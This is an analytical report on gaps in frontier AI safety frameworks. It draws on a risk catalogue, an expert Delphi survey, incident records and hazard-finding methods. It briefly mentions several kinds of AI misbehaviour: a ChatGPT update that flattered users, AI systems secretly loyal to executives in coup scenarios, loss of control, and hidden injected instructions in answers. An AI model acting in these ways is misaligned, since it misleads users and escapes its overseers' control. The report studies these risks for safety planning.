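In April 2024 the team searched an academic database and seven preprint servers for documents that classify the risks of AI, then followed up references and consulted experts. This produced 17,288 records. Software that learned from the researchers' choices moved the most promising records to the top, so they could stop after screening 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 they had added 31 more that experts recommended, for a total of 74. They copied 1,725 risks from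 these documents, keeping the original wording where they could.

To sort the risks, the team started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. Whenever a risk did not fit, they changed the categories and tried again. Many of the risks that did not fit concerned failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and races between developers. The final version has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. The team placed 1,506 of the 1,725 risks, and the rest were too vague or were not really risks.

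The existing frameworks covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range of one to 20. Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the subdomains as a checklist. Anyone can check a published scenario set the same way, by marking which of the 24 it covers. This takes an afternoon. It can show that a harm is missing but not whether the omission matters, because the catalogue has no estimates of likelihood or severity.

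### A coverage audit of two lists

The table applies the checklist to the Frontier Model Forum's three domains and to the four risks that the European code requires companies to assess. A subdomain counts as reached if a company following the list would have to examine at least part of that subdomain.

| Subdomain | Reached by the Forum's domains | Reached by the European code's four risks |
|---|---|---|
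| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | CBRN weapons, cyber threats | CBRN weapons, cyber offence |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Autonomous behaviour | Loss of control |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | All three domains, but not persuasion | All four risks |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | No | Harmful manipulation, but not surveillance |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | No | Harmful manipulation, if it is large-scale or aimed at important decision-makers |
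| Loss of consensus reality | No | Harmful manipulation, if someone causes it deliberately |
| The other 18 subdomains | No | No |

The Forum's domains cover three subdomains, and the European risks cover six because they include harmful manipulation. A more generous count might include "loss of human agency" under loss of control, which would raise the totals to four and seven. The code's further examples, such as discrimination, public mental health and the concentration of power, would add at least three more subdomains for a company that decided they applied to its models.

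Not all eighteen unmarked rows are mistakes, since readers would not expect a framework for catastrophic misuse to cover the carbon footprint of data centres. Threat modelling also starts with an actor who has a goal, but only 35 per cent of the risks in the catalogue are intentional. A list of attacks will therefore miss most of the catalogue, including every harm that people cause by using AI carelessly.

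An audit can mislead because of how persuasion is classified. Five of the 24 definitions mention the manipulation of people. One of them is "dangerous capabilities", which combines persuasion and political strategy with weapons development, cyber offence, deception and other skills. A company that tests only for biology and hacking can tick that row, and the audit then won't show that it failed to test persuasion. The researchers made a similar compromise when they filed each risk under its single most relevant heading, since a scenario in which AI writes propaganda could fit several. An auditor who cares about cognitive attacks should therefore check each capability in the "dangerous capabilities" row separately.

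### What the experts rated most severe

The same research group then tried to supply the missing estimates with a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' anonymous answers and reasons. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts. Each expert recruited had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to the field.

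The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030 if governments and organisations added no new safeguards against it. Level 3 ("substantial") means 1 to 99 deaths, level 4 ("severe") means up to a million, and level 5 ("catastrophic") means more than a million. The levels have equivalents for nine other kinds of harm, such as financial loss and damage to privacy or democratic norms. If an expert gave the levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points, the risk's mean severity would be 3.15 and its chance of catastrophe 15 per cent.

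| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Reached by the two lists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | Both |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | Neither |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Both |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | Neither |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Neither |

The order within this group means very little, because the scores are almost identical. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a catastrophe from power centralisation, 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, overlaps with the one for false information, 8.9 to 18.1 per cent. More importantly, three of the five are on neither list, although the European code mentions concentrated power as an example. None of the three has its own category in the frameworks of Meta, OpenAI or Google DeepMind either.

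"False information" in this study means errors that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently, such as a chatbot's wrong medical advice. Its high rating therefore does not cover influence operations, which belong under "disinformation". Developers also work on false information outside their safety frameworks, by testing how often their models get facts wrong. One can reasonably call such errors an ordinary quality problem, although the experts thought that enough of them could do severe harm.

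Competitive dynamics, a race in which developers release unsafe systems to stay ahead, is hard to put into a scenario set. No test of a model can detect it. It is better understood as a condition that makes the other harms more likely. A company could respond to it only by agreeing on limits with its rivals or accepting rules that bind them all.

The omission of power centralisation is harder to defend. The definition covers AI that concentrates power and wealth among those who own or control the most powerful systems. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar showed that part of this risk fits the usual form of a threat scenario, with a head of state or a company's leaders as the actor and AI systems secretly loyal to them as the capability. A developer that adopted the scenario would have to list its own executives as possible attackers, which may be why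 developers have left it out. The experts also thought the risk would be hard to reduce. They still put the chance of a catastrophe from power centralisation at 11 per cent if governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce each risk, whereas their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7 per cent.

### How far to trust the ratings

The first main finding in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, is that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures this way, because the catastrophes are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts for a combined estimate.

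They also caution that the experts are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. In earlier research, specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good generalist forecasters did. The experts who volunteered for the survey may be more worried than their colleagues, and they rated the subjects they had chosen to work on. Men made up 68 per cent of the panel, and 79 per cent of its members came from Europe or North America. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 in the lack of transparency of AI systems.

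The team had to raise the scale's financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Even $100 billion is only about a thousandth of the world's annual output, yet the scale equates it with a million deaths. OpenAI's definition of severe harm pairs a similar sum with only thousands of deaths or grave injuries. Some of the high percentages in the Delphi study may therefore reflect expensive damage more than mass death. The scale also has a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

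The scale rates cognitive attacks inconsistently. Its democratic norms column puts "election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns" at level 2, alongside injuries without deaths and losses of up to $1 million, while its harmful content column puts nationwide disinformation at level 4. An expert could give the same influence operation either score, depending on the column. Still, the scale lets experts count damage to politics directly, which neither the American planning scenarios nor OpenAI's severity threshold allows.

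The experts' answers to another question suggest that the severity scores may understate this worry. All 272 could choose up to three risks that concerned them most, whatever their expertise. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), power centralisation (23.5), disinformation and influence (22.1), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 each). Two of these five describe damage to public debate, and neither was among the five rated most severe. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry most about risks that are prominent outside their own field, or may care about things that the scale captures badly. The severity scores are the better guide if the first explanation is right, and the stated concerns are if the second is, but the study doesn't show which is correct.

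### Deskilling and addiction

Overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth for severity. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) argue in *Brainrot* that the field neglects two consequences of overreliance, deskilling and addiction. Deskilling is the gradual loss of abilities that people hand over to AI, and addiction is use that people can't control even though it harms them.

To measure the neglect, they collected the technical reports and system cards that seven developers published between 2022 and 2025 for the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok models. They searched these for keywords on each topic and checked by hand that every match was relevant. Hate speech, illegal content, weapons, hacking and factual errors came up widely, but deskilling and addiction were hardly mentioned. They then searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI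 conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned safety and ten concerned cognitive or mental health. From 2022 on, they found no papers on deskilling and only two on addiction.

The contrast is too large for a few missed papers to explain, but the method probably exaggerates it. The search terms for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so the search could miss a paper about students who stop checking a chatbot's answers. There were too many conference papers to check by hand. Researchers on human behaviour also tend to publish elsewhere, and much of the evidence that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite comes from medical journals and conferences on human-computer interaction. Their count shows that engineers neglect the subject, which matters because they write the tests, but it doesn't show whether other researchers do.

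In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT to the standard safety tests for its future models. China has issued rules for humanlike AI services that include reminders and limits on the time people spend with them. But emotional reliance is still not a category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, so the framework would not oblige the company to hold back a model because of its result on that test. The closest scenario in a frontier framework is Meta's, in which people lose the skill to supervise AI, but Meta's concern there is the resulting loss of control rather than the effect on the people themselves.

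The evidence of harm is still thin. Most studies rely on what people report about themselves at a single moment, which makes it hard to tell whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more. Addiction to AI is not a recognised diagnosis. One of the better studies of deskilling, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), followed four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. If AI was the cause, doctors working without it missed precancerous growths in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients than before.

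Neither harm would meet the companies' usual criteria, since both develop slowly and people can often recover from them. That is a reason to treat them differently from nerve gas, but a weaker reason to have no published threshold for them anywhere, particularly for products that hundreds of millions of people use every week.

### Comparing the lists with recorded incidents

An auditor can also look at what has already gone wrong. The AI Incident Database, which was inspired by aviation safety records and opened to the public in 2020, collects events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Most entries come from news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index* counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56 per cent more than for 2023. Some of that growth may come from wider use of AI and some from more attention by journalists.

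Many of the database's older entries concern crashes of self-driving cars, wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition, and biased decisions by algorithms. Since 2023, a large share of new entries have involved fabricated videos, cloned voices and impersonation scams. The database also includes influence operations, such as the automated calls in January 2024 that imitated President Joe Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. It contains no mass-casualty biological attack that depended on AI, because none is known to have happened.

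A scenario set based on this record would put fraud near the top and leave out biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum did the opposite, and it had good reason to include catastrophes, since a harm that would kill thousands is worth preparing for before the first case. Many entries in a category show that the harm is real and that leaving it out needs explaining, but a category with no entries may be imaginary, rare, or invisible to the people who keep the record. Fraud has many entries, which supports Meta's decision to include large-scale scams and counts against the Forum's choice of three domains.

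A harm gets into the database only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and tells a journalist or an editor. Suppose that 60 per cent of the victims of an AI scam notice the loss, half of those realise that AI was involved, and one in ten of those cases reaches the news. The database then records three in every 100 cases. If 5 per cent of people who lose a skill notice, a fifth of those blame AI, and one in ten of those cases reaches the news, it records one in every 1,000. With these invented figures, the database would show 30 times as many scams as lost skills even if the two harms were equally common.

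The colonoscopy study illustrates the problem. None of those 60 patients would know that a doctor had missed anything, and each doctor would notice only slightly fewer findings in a week. Researchers found the loss by comparing two periods, and no single case was an incident. By contrast, factual errors are well documented when lawyers submit invented precedents, because judges write decisions about them. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has collected hundreds of these decisions. Courts have people who are paid to check, but false information probably does more damage elsewhere.

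Concealment, like slowness, makes a harm less likely to be recorded, so the database probably under-records careful influence operations too. Power centralisation hardly fits a database of incidents, because a company can gain influence over a government through lawful contracts without causing an incident on any particular day.

### Omissions that every test may share

These comparisons are not fully independent. The catalogue began with a taxonomy from DeepMind, which is owned by Google, one of the developers under examination. Its list of "dangerous capabilities" also closely matches the one in a 2023 paper led by another DeepMind researcher, Toby Shevlane, which is among the 74 documents. The experts rated only the catalogue's 24 subdomains. Stephen Casper helped to compile the catalogue, contributed to the Delphi study and co-wrote the Belfer Center's pre-mortem on AI-assisted terrorism.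 Such overlap is normal in a small field and doesn't make any of the work wrong, but it makes agreement between the lists, the catalogue and the experts weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected sources.

A risk can also be included in the catalogue but drop out of the main expert results. Only 3 per cent of the frameworks in the catalogue cover the welfare of AI systems, the possibility that some of them could be harmed. The catalogue still gives it a subdomain, and the experts were asked to rate it. But none of the ten kinds of harm on the scale could apply to an AI system, and the experts' comments showed that they didn't know how to answer. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant. The scale doesn't cover harm to animals either, and the catalogue has no subdomain for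 it.

More harms may be missing because of language and geography. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that were not in English because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. They also excluded documents about a single country or a single kind of risk. Of the 211 panel members whose region is known, 17 came from Asia and two from Africa. Google DeepMind's persuasion results varied by country, so some harms probably do too. A harm that people describe mainly in Hindi or Swahili could be absent from the catalogue, the panel's ratings, the English-language news and every company's framework, and the four sources would seem to confirm one another.

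## The fault-tree experiment and the methods for finding missing scenarios

People who know that a list is incomplete still tend to underestimate how much is missing from it. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed this in *Fault Trees* by giving people a fault tree of possible reasons a car won't start, with some branches secretly left out.

### Why a car won't start

Ninety-three college students saw the full tree, which had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Everyone was told that the named branches "probably don't cover all possibilities". Participants then estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips were due to each branch.

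Removing a branch from a diagram does nothing to real cars, so its causes should have moved to "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 39 per cent of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8 per cent to other problems. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 per cent under "all other problems". They put 14 per cent there. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, reported the figures for all the groups, including professional mechanics:

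| Group | People | Given to "all other problems" | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branch | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

When the tree left out the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the students gave most of the missing share to the remaining branches. The battery's share rose from 26 to 43 per cent.

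The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. That is a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with about a sixth for students given the same shortened tree. But there were only 29 mechanics, and even they gave the category half of what it should have had.

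A second study produced the same pattern, and people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start from any cause. A short list can therefore make the total danger look smaller as well as distort the shares. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. The American planners of 2006 gave chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks ten separate scenarios and cyber attacks one, which may have made the first group look more dominant than the evidence about likelihood warranted.

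Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to estimate their "other" category from the operating record. Frontier AI has only a short record, so developers mostly have to use judgement, and the car experiment shows that judgement is a poor substitute. OpenAI's 2023 sample scorecard included a category of this kind, "unknown unknowns", and rated it "Low".

### Explanations and doubts

The Oregon psychologists attributed the result to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The word "battery" on a chart brings several faults to mind, while "all other problems" brings almost none.

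Two other explanations are less damaging. Someone whose tree has no starting system branch might remember the starter motor but count it as an engine problem. Participants may also have trusted whoever drew the chart to include the main causes, which is sensible with most charts. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and watched people come up with causes and sort causes into branches. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that ambiguous branches can add to the problem.

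Ambiguity affects AI lists too. The category "cyber" includes tricking an employee into giving up a password, so a reader may assume it also covers tricking a million voters. Readers' trust in the list probably matters even more, because the companies and governments that publish these lists are the obvious authorities.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still did not adjust fully. In another of its experiments, people who had to think of many further causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to think of only a few. They apparently took the difficulty of thinking of many causes as a sign that such causes were rare. The people who judged by this difficulty were the less knowledgeable ones. A workshop that asks for many further causes could therefore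 lead less knowledgeable participants to underestimate what is missing.

A team asked to name twenty dangers missing from a safety framework may get stuck after eight and conclude that the framework is nearly complete, when the team has only run out of ideas. *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, Strigini's review of the relevant psychology for safety engineers, recommends treating listing events and estimating how often they happen as separate jobs.

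Tversky and Koehler (1994) gave a general account of such effects in *Support Theory*. In their theory, people judge an event more probable when its description spells out the ways it could happen. The effect is weaker when people judge frequencies, but it was large in the car experiment, which asked for frequencies (cases out of every 100).

Later experiments found that giving examples of a category can also lower people's estimates of its probability, if the examples are unrepresentative. If a framework's only example of manipulation were a model that can make a president do anything, readers might therefore dismiss the category. Fake neighbours and forged health notices would be better examples.

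There are good reasons not to treat the experiment as a measurement of how experts behave at work. Strigini points out that most studies of bias used laypeople, often psychology students, and that later research blamed some of the errors on confusingly worded questions. He still thinks engineers should know the results, so that they can avoid giving experts tasks in the form that produced the errors. The Oregon team also had no record of why cars really failed to start, so although they showed that the groups were inconsistent with one another, even the full-tree group may have been wrong. But the mechanics had years of experience with broken cars, and nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

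### Methods that search by rule

Omissions are hard to notice, so analysts need a procedure that makes them consider scenarios they would otherwise miss. Engineers and planners have developed several. The examples below apply them to an imaginary company whose AI system talks to 50 million people a day.

The British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team takes each part of a plant, states what it is meant to do, and applies a fixed set of guide words to that intention. For a pipe, "more" could mean too much pressure and "reverse" could mean liquid flowing backwards. For an AI system, the intention might be to give each person an accurate answer to their question.

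| Guide word | What could go wrong | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | The system gives no answer | People get no advice during a flood because the service is overloaded |
| More | Conversations last much longer than intended | Some users spend hours a day on it and neglect their friends |
| Part of | Answers are accurate but one-sided | Voters hear only the good arguments for one candidate |
| As well as | Answers contain something extra | Hidden instructions add political messages to cooking advice |
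| Reverse | Answers are the opposite of the truth | Residents believe that safe water is contaminated |
| Other than | Something else answers | A forged copy of the service misleads people who trust the original |

The last four rows are cognitive attacks if someone causes them deliberately. A team of engineers with no interest in propaganda could find them by working down the table. The method starts from what a system's makers intend and looks for departures from it, so it is poor at finding harm from a system that does exactly what its makers want, such as when users gradually stop checking facts for themselves.

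Henry Potts and colleagues (2014) tested two methods of this family at a clinic for patients taking blood-thinning drugs. One workshop used a quicker relative of HAZOP based on "what if" questions and found 61 risks. The other went through the clinic's procedures step by step, asking how each could fail, and found 72. Neither method came near a complete list. Fewer than half the risks on either list were on the other, and both lists overlapped little with what earlier investigations and staff interviews had revealed.

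**Control analysis.** Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every part works as designed. Analysts draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller gets back. They then consider four ways an action can be unsafe: the controller fails to take it, takes it when it does harm, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

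In the imaginary company, staff control the AI system by releasing updates, and they judge how it is doing partly by users' ratings. An analyst would ask when releasing an update does harm. One case is when users rate flattery highly, because the next version will then flatter 50 million people a day. Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. OpenAI later said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. An analyst looking for faulty components would have found little, because nothing had broken.

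Leveson says that STPA finds everything older methods find and more. She reports that an analysis of the American missile defence system found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that officials delayed its deployment for six months. Independent evidence supports a more modest claim. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) analysed a car's collision-avoidance system with both STPA and an older method that examines the failure of each component in turn. Both methods found nearly all the types of hazard, but STPA found more software errors and the older method found more component failures. The software result is probably more relevant to an AI service.

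**Combinations.** The astronomer Fritz Zwicky promoted morphological analysis in the 1940s. A team lists the main dimensions of a problem, gives each several values, and examines every combination. For the AI system it might choose:

- four actors: a foreign state, a criminal gang, an advertiser and the company itself
- three methods: private conversation, slanted answers and mass posting
- four audiences: voters, patients, children and officials
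- three effects: a changed decision, lost trust and dependence

This gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 combinations. The team strikes out the contradictory ones and reads through the rest. In one of them, the company itself gives voters slanted answers to change a decision, a scenario few employees would volunteer in a meeting. The evidence for the method comes mostly from people who have run such workshops. Multiplying the options guarantees more combinations than a brainstorm would produce, but there is little controlled evidence that the method produces more scenarios worth keeping.

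Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer, introduced hierarchical holographic modelling in 1981. Analysts describe the same system from several overlapping perspectives and break each one down into possible sources of risk. An engineer looking at the AI system sees wrong answers, an economist sees newspapers losing the readers who pay for the reporting the answers depend on, and a diplomat sees a foreign government threatening to ban the service unless it changes what it says about a border. Kaplan and Garrick thought the method useful enough to work with Haimes on fitting it into their definition of risk. Most of the published support comes from applications to systems such as water supplies and military operations, in which analysts found many risks but had no comparison group.

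In a **pre-mortem**, participants imagine that a disaster has already happened, and each writes down why before anyone speaks. Staff at an AI company might imagine that it is 2030 and half the country refuses to accept an election result, after a campaign in which people put most of their questions to the company's system. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the exercise in 2007, wrote that imagining an event as past improves people's ability to identify the correct reasons for it by 30 per cent. The experiment behind that figure, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), measured the explanations people gave but did not check whether they were correct. The explanations depended on whether people were told the event was certain, not on whether it lay in the past or the future.

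In a later experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), a pre-mortem reduced people's confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than listing the plan's pros and cons did. Lower confidence helps against complacency, but it doesn't mean people found more real problems. The choice of disaster also limits what a pre-mortem can find, as it did in the Belfer Center's exercise on terrorism.

**The outside red team.** An outside red team is a group of people who take the attacker's side and had no part in writing the list. Its value depends heavily on its instructions. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, more than 2,000 people attacked eight language models in about 17,000 conversations, but the organisers had fixed 21 topics in advance. Such an exercise can reveal many failures within a topic but is badly suited to revealing a missing topic. The imaginary company would learn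 more by giving the team the system and asking what is worth attacking. It should probably recruit a fraud investigator, a campaign manager, a nurse and a journalist who works in Hindi before it hires another biologist.

The best reason to expect outsiders to find more scenarios comes from software design. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001) reviewed studies in which several evaluators looked for problems in the same product using the same method. Any two evaluators agreed on between 5 and 65 per cent of the problems. If people with similar training disagree that much, adding another evaluator often helps as much as adding another method.

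A team that uses any of these methods can still stop too early. Strigini describes a checklist for testing control systems in which engineers switch on one input at a time. He says it gives "an illusion of completeness" because it never tries two inputs together. Filling in every row of the guide-word table may give the same illusion for the same reason.

### Estimating how many scenarios are still missing

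Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. Software engineers have used the same method, known as capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain in a program after two people have inspected it. The method can also be applied to lists of scenarios.

Suppose two teams work separately. Team A lists 30 scenarios and team B lists 24, with 18 in common. Together they have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36. Team A found 18 of team B's 24, which is 75 per cent. If team A is equally good at finding the scenarios that team B missed, its 30 are 75 per cent of all the scenarios there are. The total is therefore:

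N = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

So about four are still missing. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and even if every assumption held, the true total could plausibly be from 36 to about 45.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the teams search independently. Suppose there are 60 scenarios and both teams trained in biology and computer security. Their training lets them recognise 40 of the scenarios, of which team A finds 75 per cent and team B finds 60 per cent. The other 20 concern elections, public trust and lost skills, and neither team would think of them. Team A then lists 30 scenarios, team B lists 24, and on average they have 18 in common. The formula again gives 40. It would still give 40 if there were 200 scenarios that neither team could imagine, because it estimates only how many scenarios people with this training could find.

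Contact between the teams makes the estimate even less reliable. If they had compared notes and had 22 scenarios in common instead of 18, the estimate would fall to about 33, and the 32 they had found would look almost complete. Lionel Briand and colleagues (2000) tested several versions of the method on software inspections in which they knew the true number of defects. They found that most of the estimates were too low and advised against relying on them with fewer than four inspectors.

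The formula can give false reassurance when applied carelessly to AI safety rules. OpenAI's 2023 framework had four categories, the European code names four risks, and the two sets correspond closely. Counting all four as matches gives an estimated total of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, which would mean that nothing is missing. But the European drafters had favoured risks that were already on earlier lists, so their list was hardly an independent sample. Strigini makes the general point that agreement among experts on a difficult question is little guarantee that they are right unless someone has also examined their methods.

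Low overlap between two lists is more informative than high overlap. In the clinic that Potts and colleagues studied, the two lists of 61 and 72 risks had at most 30 in common. The formula then gives a total of at least 146, when the two workshops had found 103. That estimate may be too high, because methods that look in different places will overlap less than independent ones, but it is a good reason to keep looking. A company could learn a lot from a second team chosen to be as unlike the first as possible, provided it treats a small overlap as a warning that risks are missing and doesn't assume from a large one that the list is nearly complete.

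### Proposals made for AI

Several researchers have tried to adapt such methods to AI, some to search for new scenarios and others to describe familiar ones better. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, mostly describes familiar ones. Chin traces the steps from a hazard to an event and its consequences for six risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capability, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

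Chin selected the six from risks that the literature commonly discusses, and chose the first three because leading companies already test for them. Harmful manipulation is not among the six, although Chin mentions that the European code includes it. A method that starts from commonly discussed risks can reveal missing steps and safeguards in an accepted scenario, but it will rarely reveal a missing scenario.

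Chin's seven dimensions for describing a risk are more promising as a search tool. They are:

- whether the harm is intentional
- whether it comes from a model's skill or its failure
- whether humans, AI or both cause it
- whether one agent is involved or many
- whether the path to harm is linear
- whether the harm spreads beyond the people involved
- whether it is a direct effect or a later consequence

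The cause has three possible values and each of the other six dimensions has two, which gives 192 combinations that an analyst could go through using Zwicky's method. Chin describes CBRN risk as intentional, skilled, human, single-agent, linear, confined to those involved and direct. A covert campaign that uses thousands of AI personas to turn a city against its water utility is also intentional and skilled but shares none of the other traits. The labels are debatable, though, since an epidemic would spread far beyond the people involved in starting it.

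In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with omissions. They criticize AI developers for relying on selective testing of commonly cited hazards, and adapt probabilistic risk assessment, a method based on Kaplan and Garrick's definition that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. In their version, assessors start with aspects of a system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its surroundings allow it to do. They then look for hazards associated with each aspect and trace the paths to harm both forward and backward.

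Assessors choose bands for likelihood and severity, often an order of magnitude wide, instead of exact probabilities, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. For the company with 50 million users, an assessor might identify manipulation as a risk by considering the system's capability for persuasive conversation and its reach, even if nobody had listed manipulation beforehand. Because the reasons are written down, outsiders could also challenge an omission that would otherwise go unnoticed.

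Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the nuclear comparison has limits. Engineers can divide a power plant into pumps and valves with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network that way, and its behaviour changes with each new version. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The workbook is free for developers, evaluators and regulators to use, but no published results from a developer or regulator have come to light, so it is unclear whether two teams using it on the same model would find the same hazards, or whether they would find more hazards than they would without it.

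The third proposal combines scenario writing with insurance underwriting. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible disasters into those nobody has imagined, those someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. Teams of writers would produce detailed scenarios, moving events from the first group to the second. Insurance underwriters would then estimate the likelihood and cost of each one, and decision-makers would receive a summary. This cycle would repeat indefinitely.

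Their simplest model comes from insurance. Events arrive at random at some average rate, each causes a loss of random size, and the total loss up to time t is the sum:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is one loss. If underwriters expect a particular AI disaster once in 500 years, with an average loss of $20 billion, the expected loss is $40 million a year. An analyst who relied only on past events would estimate zero, because the disaster has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues conclude from a more elaborate version of the model that the process gives more complete estimates than history alone, and that writers and underwriters should work independently.

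Part of this already exists. Under American terrorism insurance law, the government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never occurred. For 2024 it described a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the wind direction and the time of day. Insurers can evidently work with such a scenario, but the losses it covers are damage to buildings, interrupted business and workers' medical bills. If the AI personas turned residents against their water utility, underwriters could price the lost revenue and the lawsuits, but the distrust itself would count only if it cost an insured party money. Underwriters might therefore price a cognitive attack near zero even if scenario writers put it on the list.

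*Dark Speculation* supports its method with a mathematical model, and no trial with real writers and underwriters has come to light. The older methods have a slightly better record on AI. Simon Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an existing safety argument about keeping an AI system under control, and found causes of failure that he thought an unstructured analysis might miss. Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues (2023) applied STPA and a component-by-component method to image generators, and found that both could uncover social and ethical harms, although neither was designed to do so. Both studies were demonstrations by researchers who wanted to see whether the methods would work, and neither compared a team using the method with a team working without it.

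The pairing of writers and underwriters especially needs such a test. Carpenter and colleagues want scenarios rich in causal detail and argue that pricing them would temper excessive pessimism as well as complacency. But the research on unpacking suggests that detail can itself raise an estimate, and Strigini warns that people judge a rare event by how easily they can build a story that leads to it. Slovic and colleagues describe how, in the 1970s, scientists working on recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genes from different organisms, openly discussed its remote dangers. The scarier scenarios got the most publicity, people in the public debate often forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the scientists who had raised them came under attack. Researchers could test whether underwriters are any more resistant to the effect of detail by giving one group a two-line scenario and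 another group a ten-page version, then comparing their probability estimates.

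## Why some harms fall off the list, and the case for a short one

Better search methods help find harms that nobody has thought of, but they would not have helped OpenAI in 2025, because the company had already listed and rated persuasion before it dropped the category. Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies, offers an explanation for such decisions in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), which compares the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026.

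### Maynard's four filters

Maynard argues that four filters determine which risks tend to survive in the frameworks companies write for themselves:

- Measurability. Testers need some way of finding out how dangerous a model is. OpenAI made this one of its criteria in 2025.
- Severity. The harm has to be large enough to pass a threshold such as OpenAI's.
- Auditability. Outsiders need to be able to check what a company says it has done. They can check a score on a fixed set of questions far more easily than a judgement about public trust.
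- Competitive cost. Companies are reluctant to manage a risk if doing so helps their rivals. OpenAI dropped persuasion within two months of holding back its deep research model over it, which fits this filter but proves nothing about motive.

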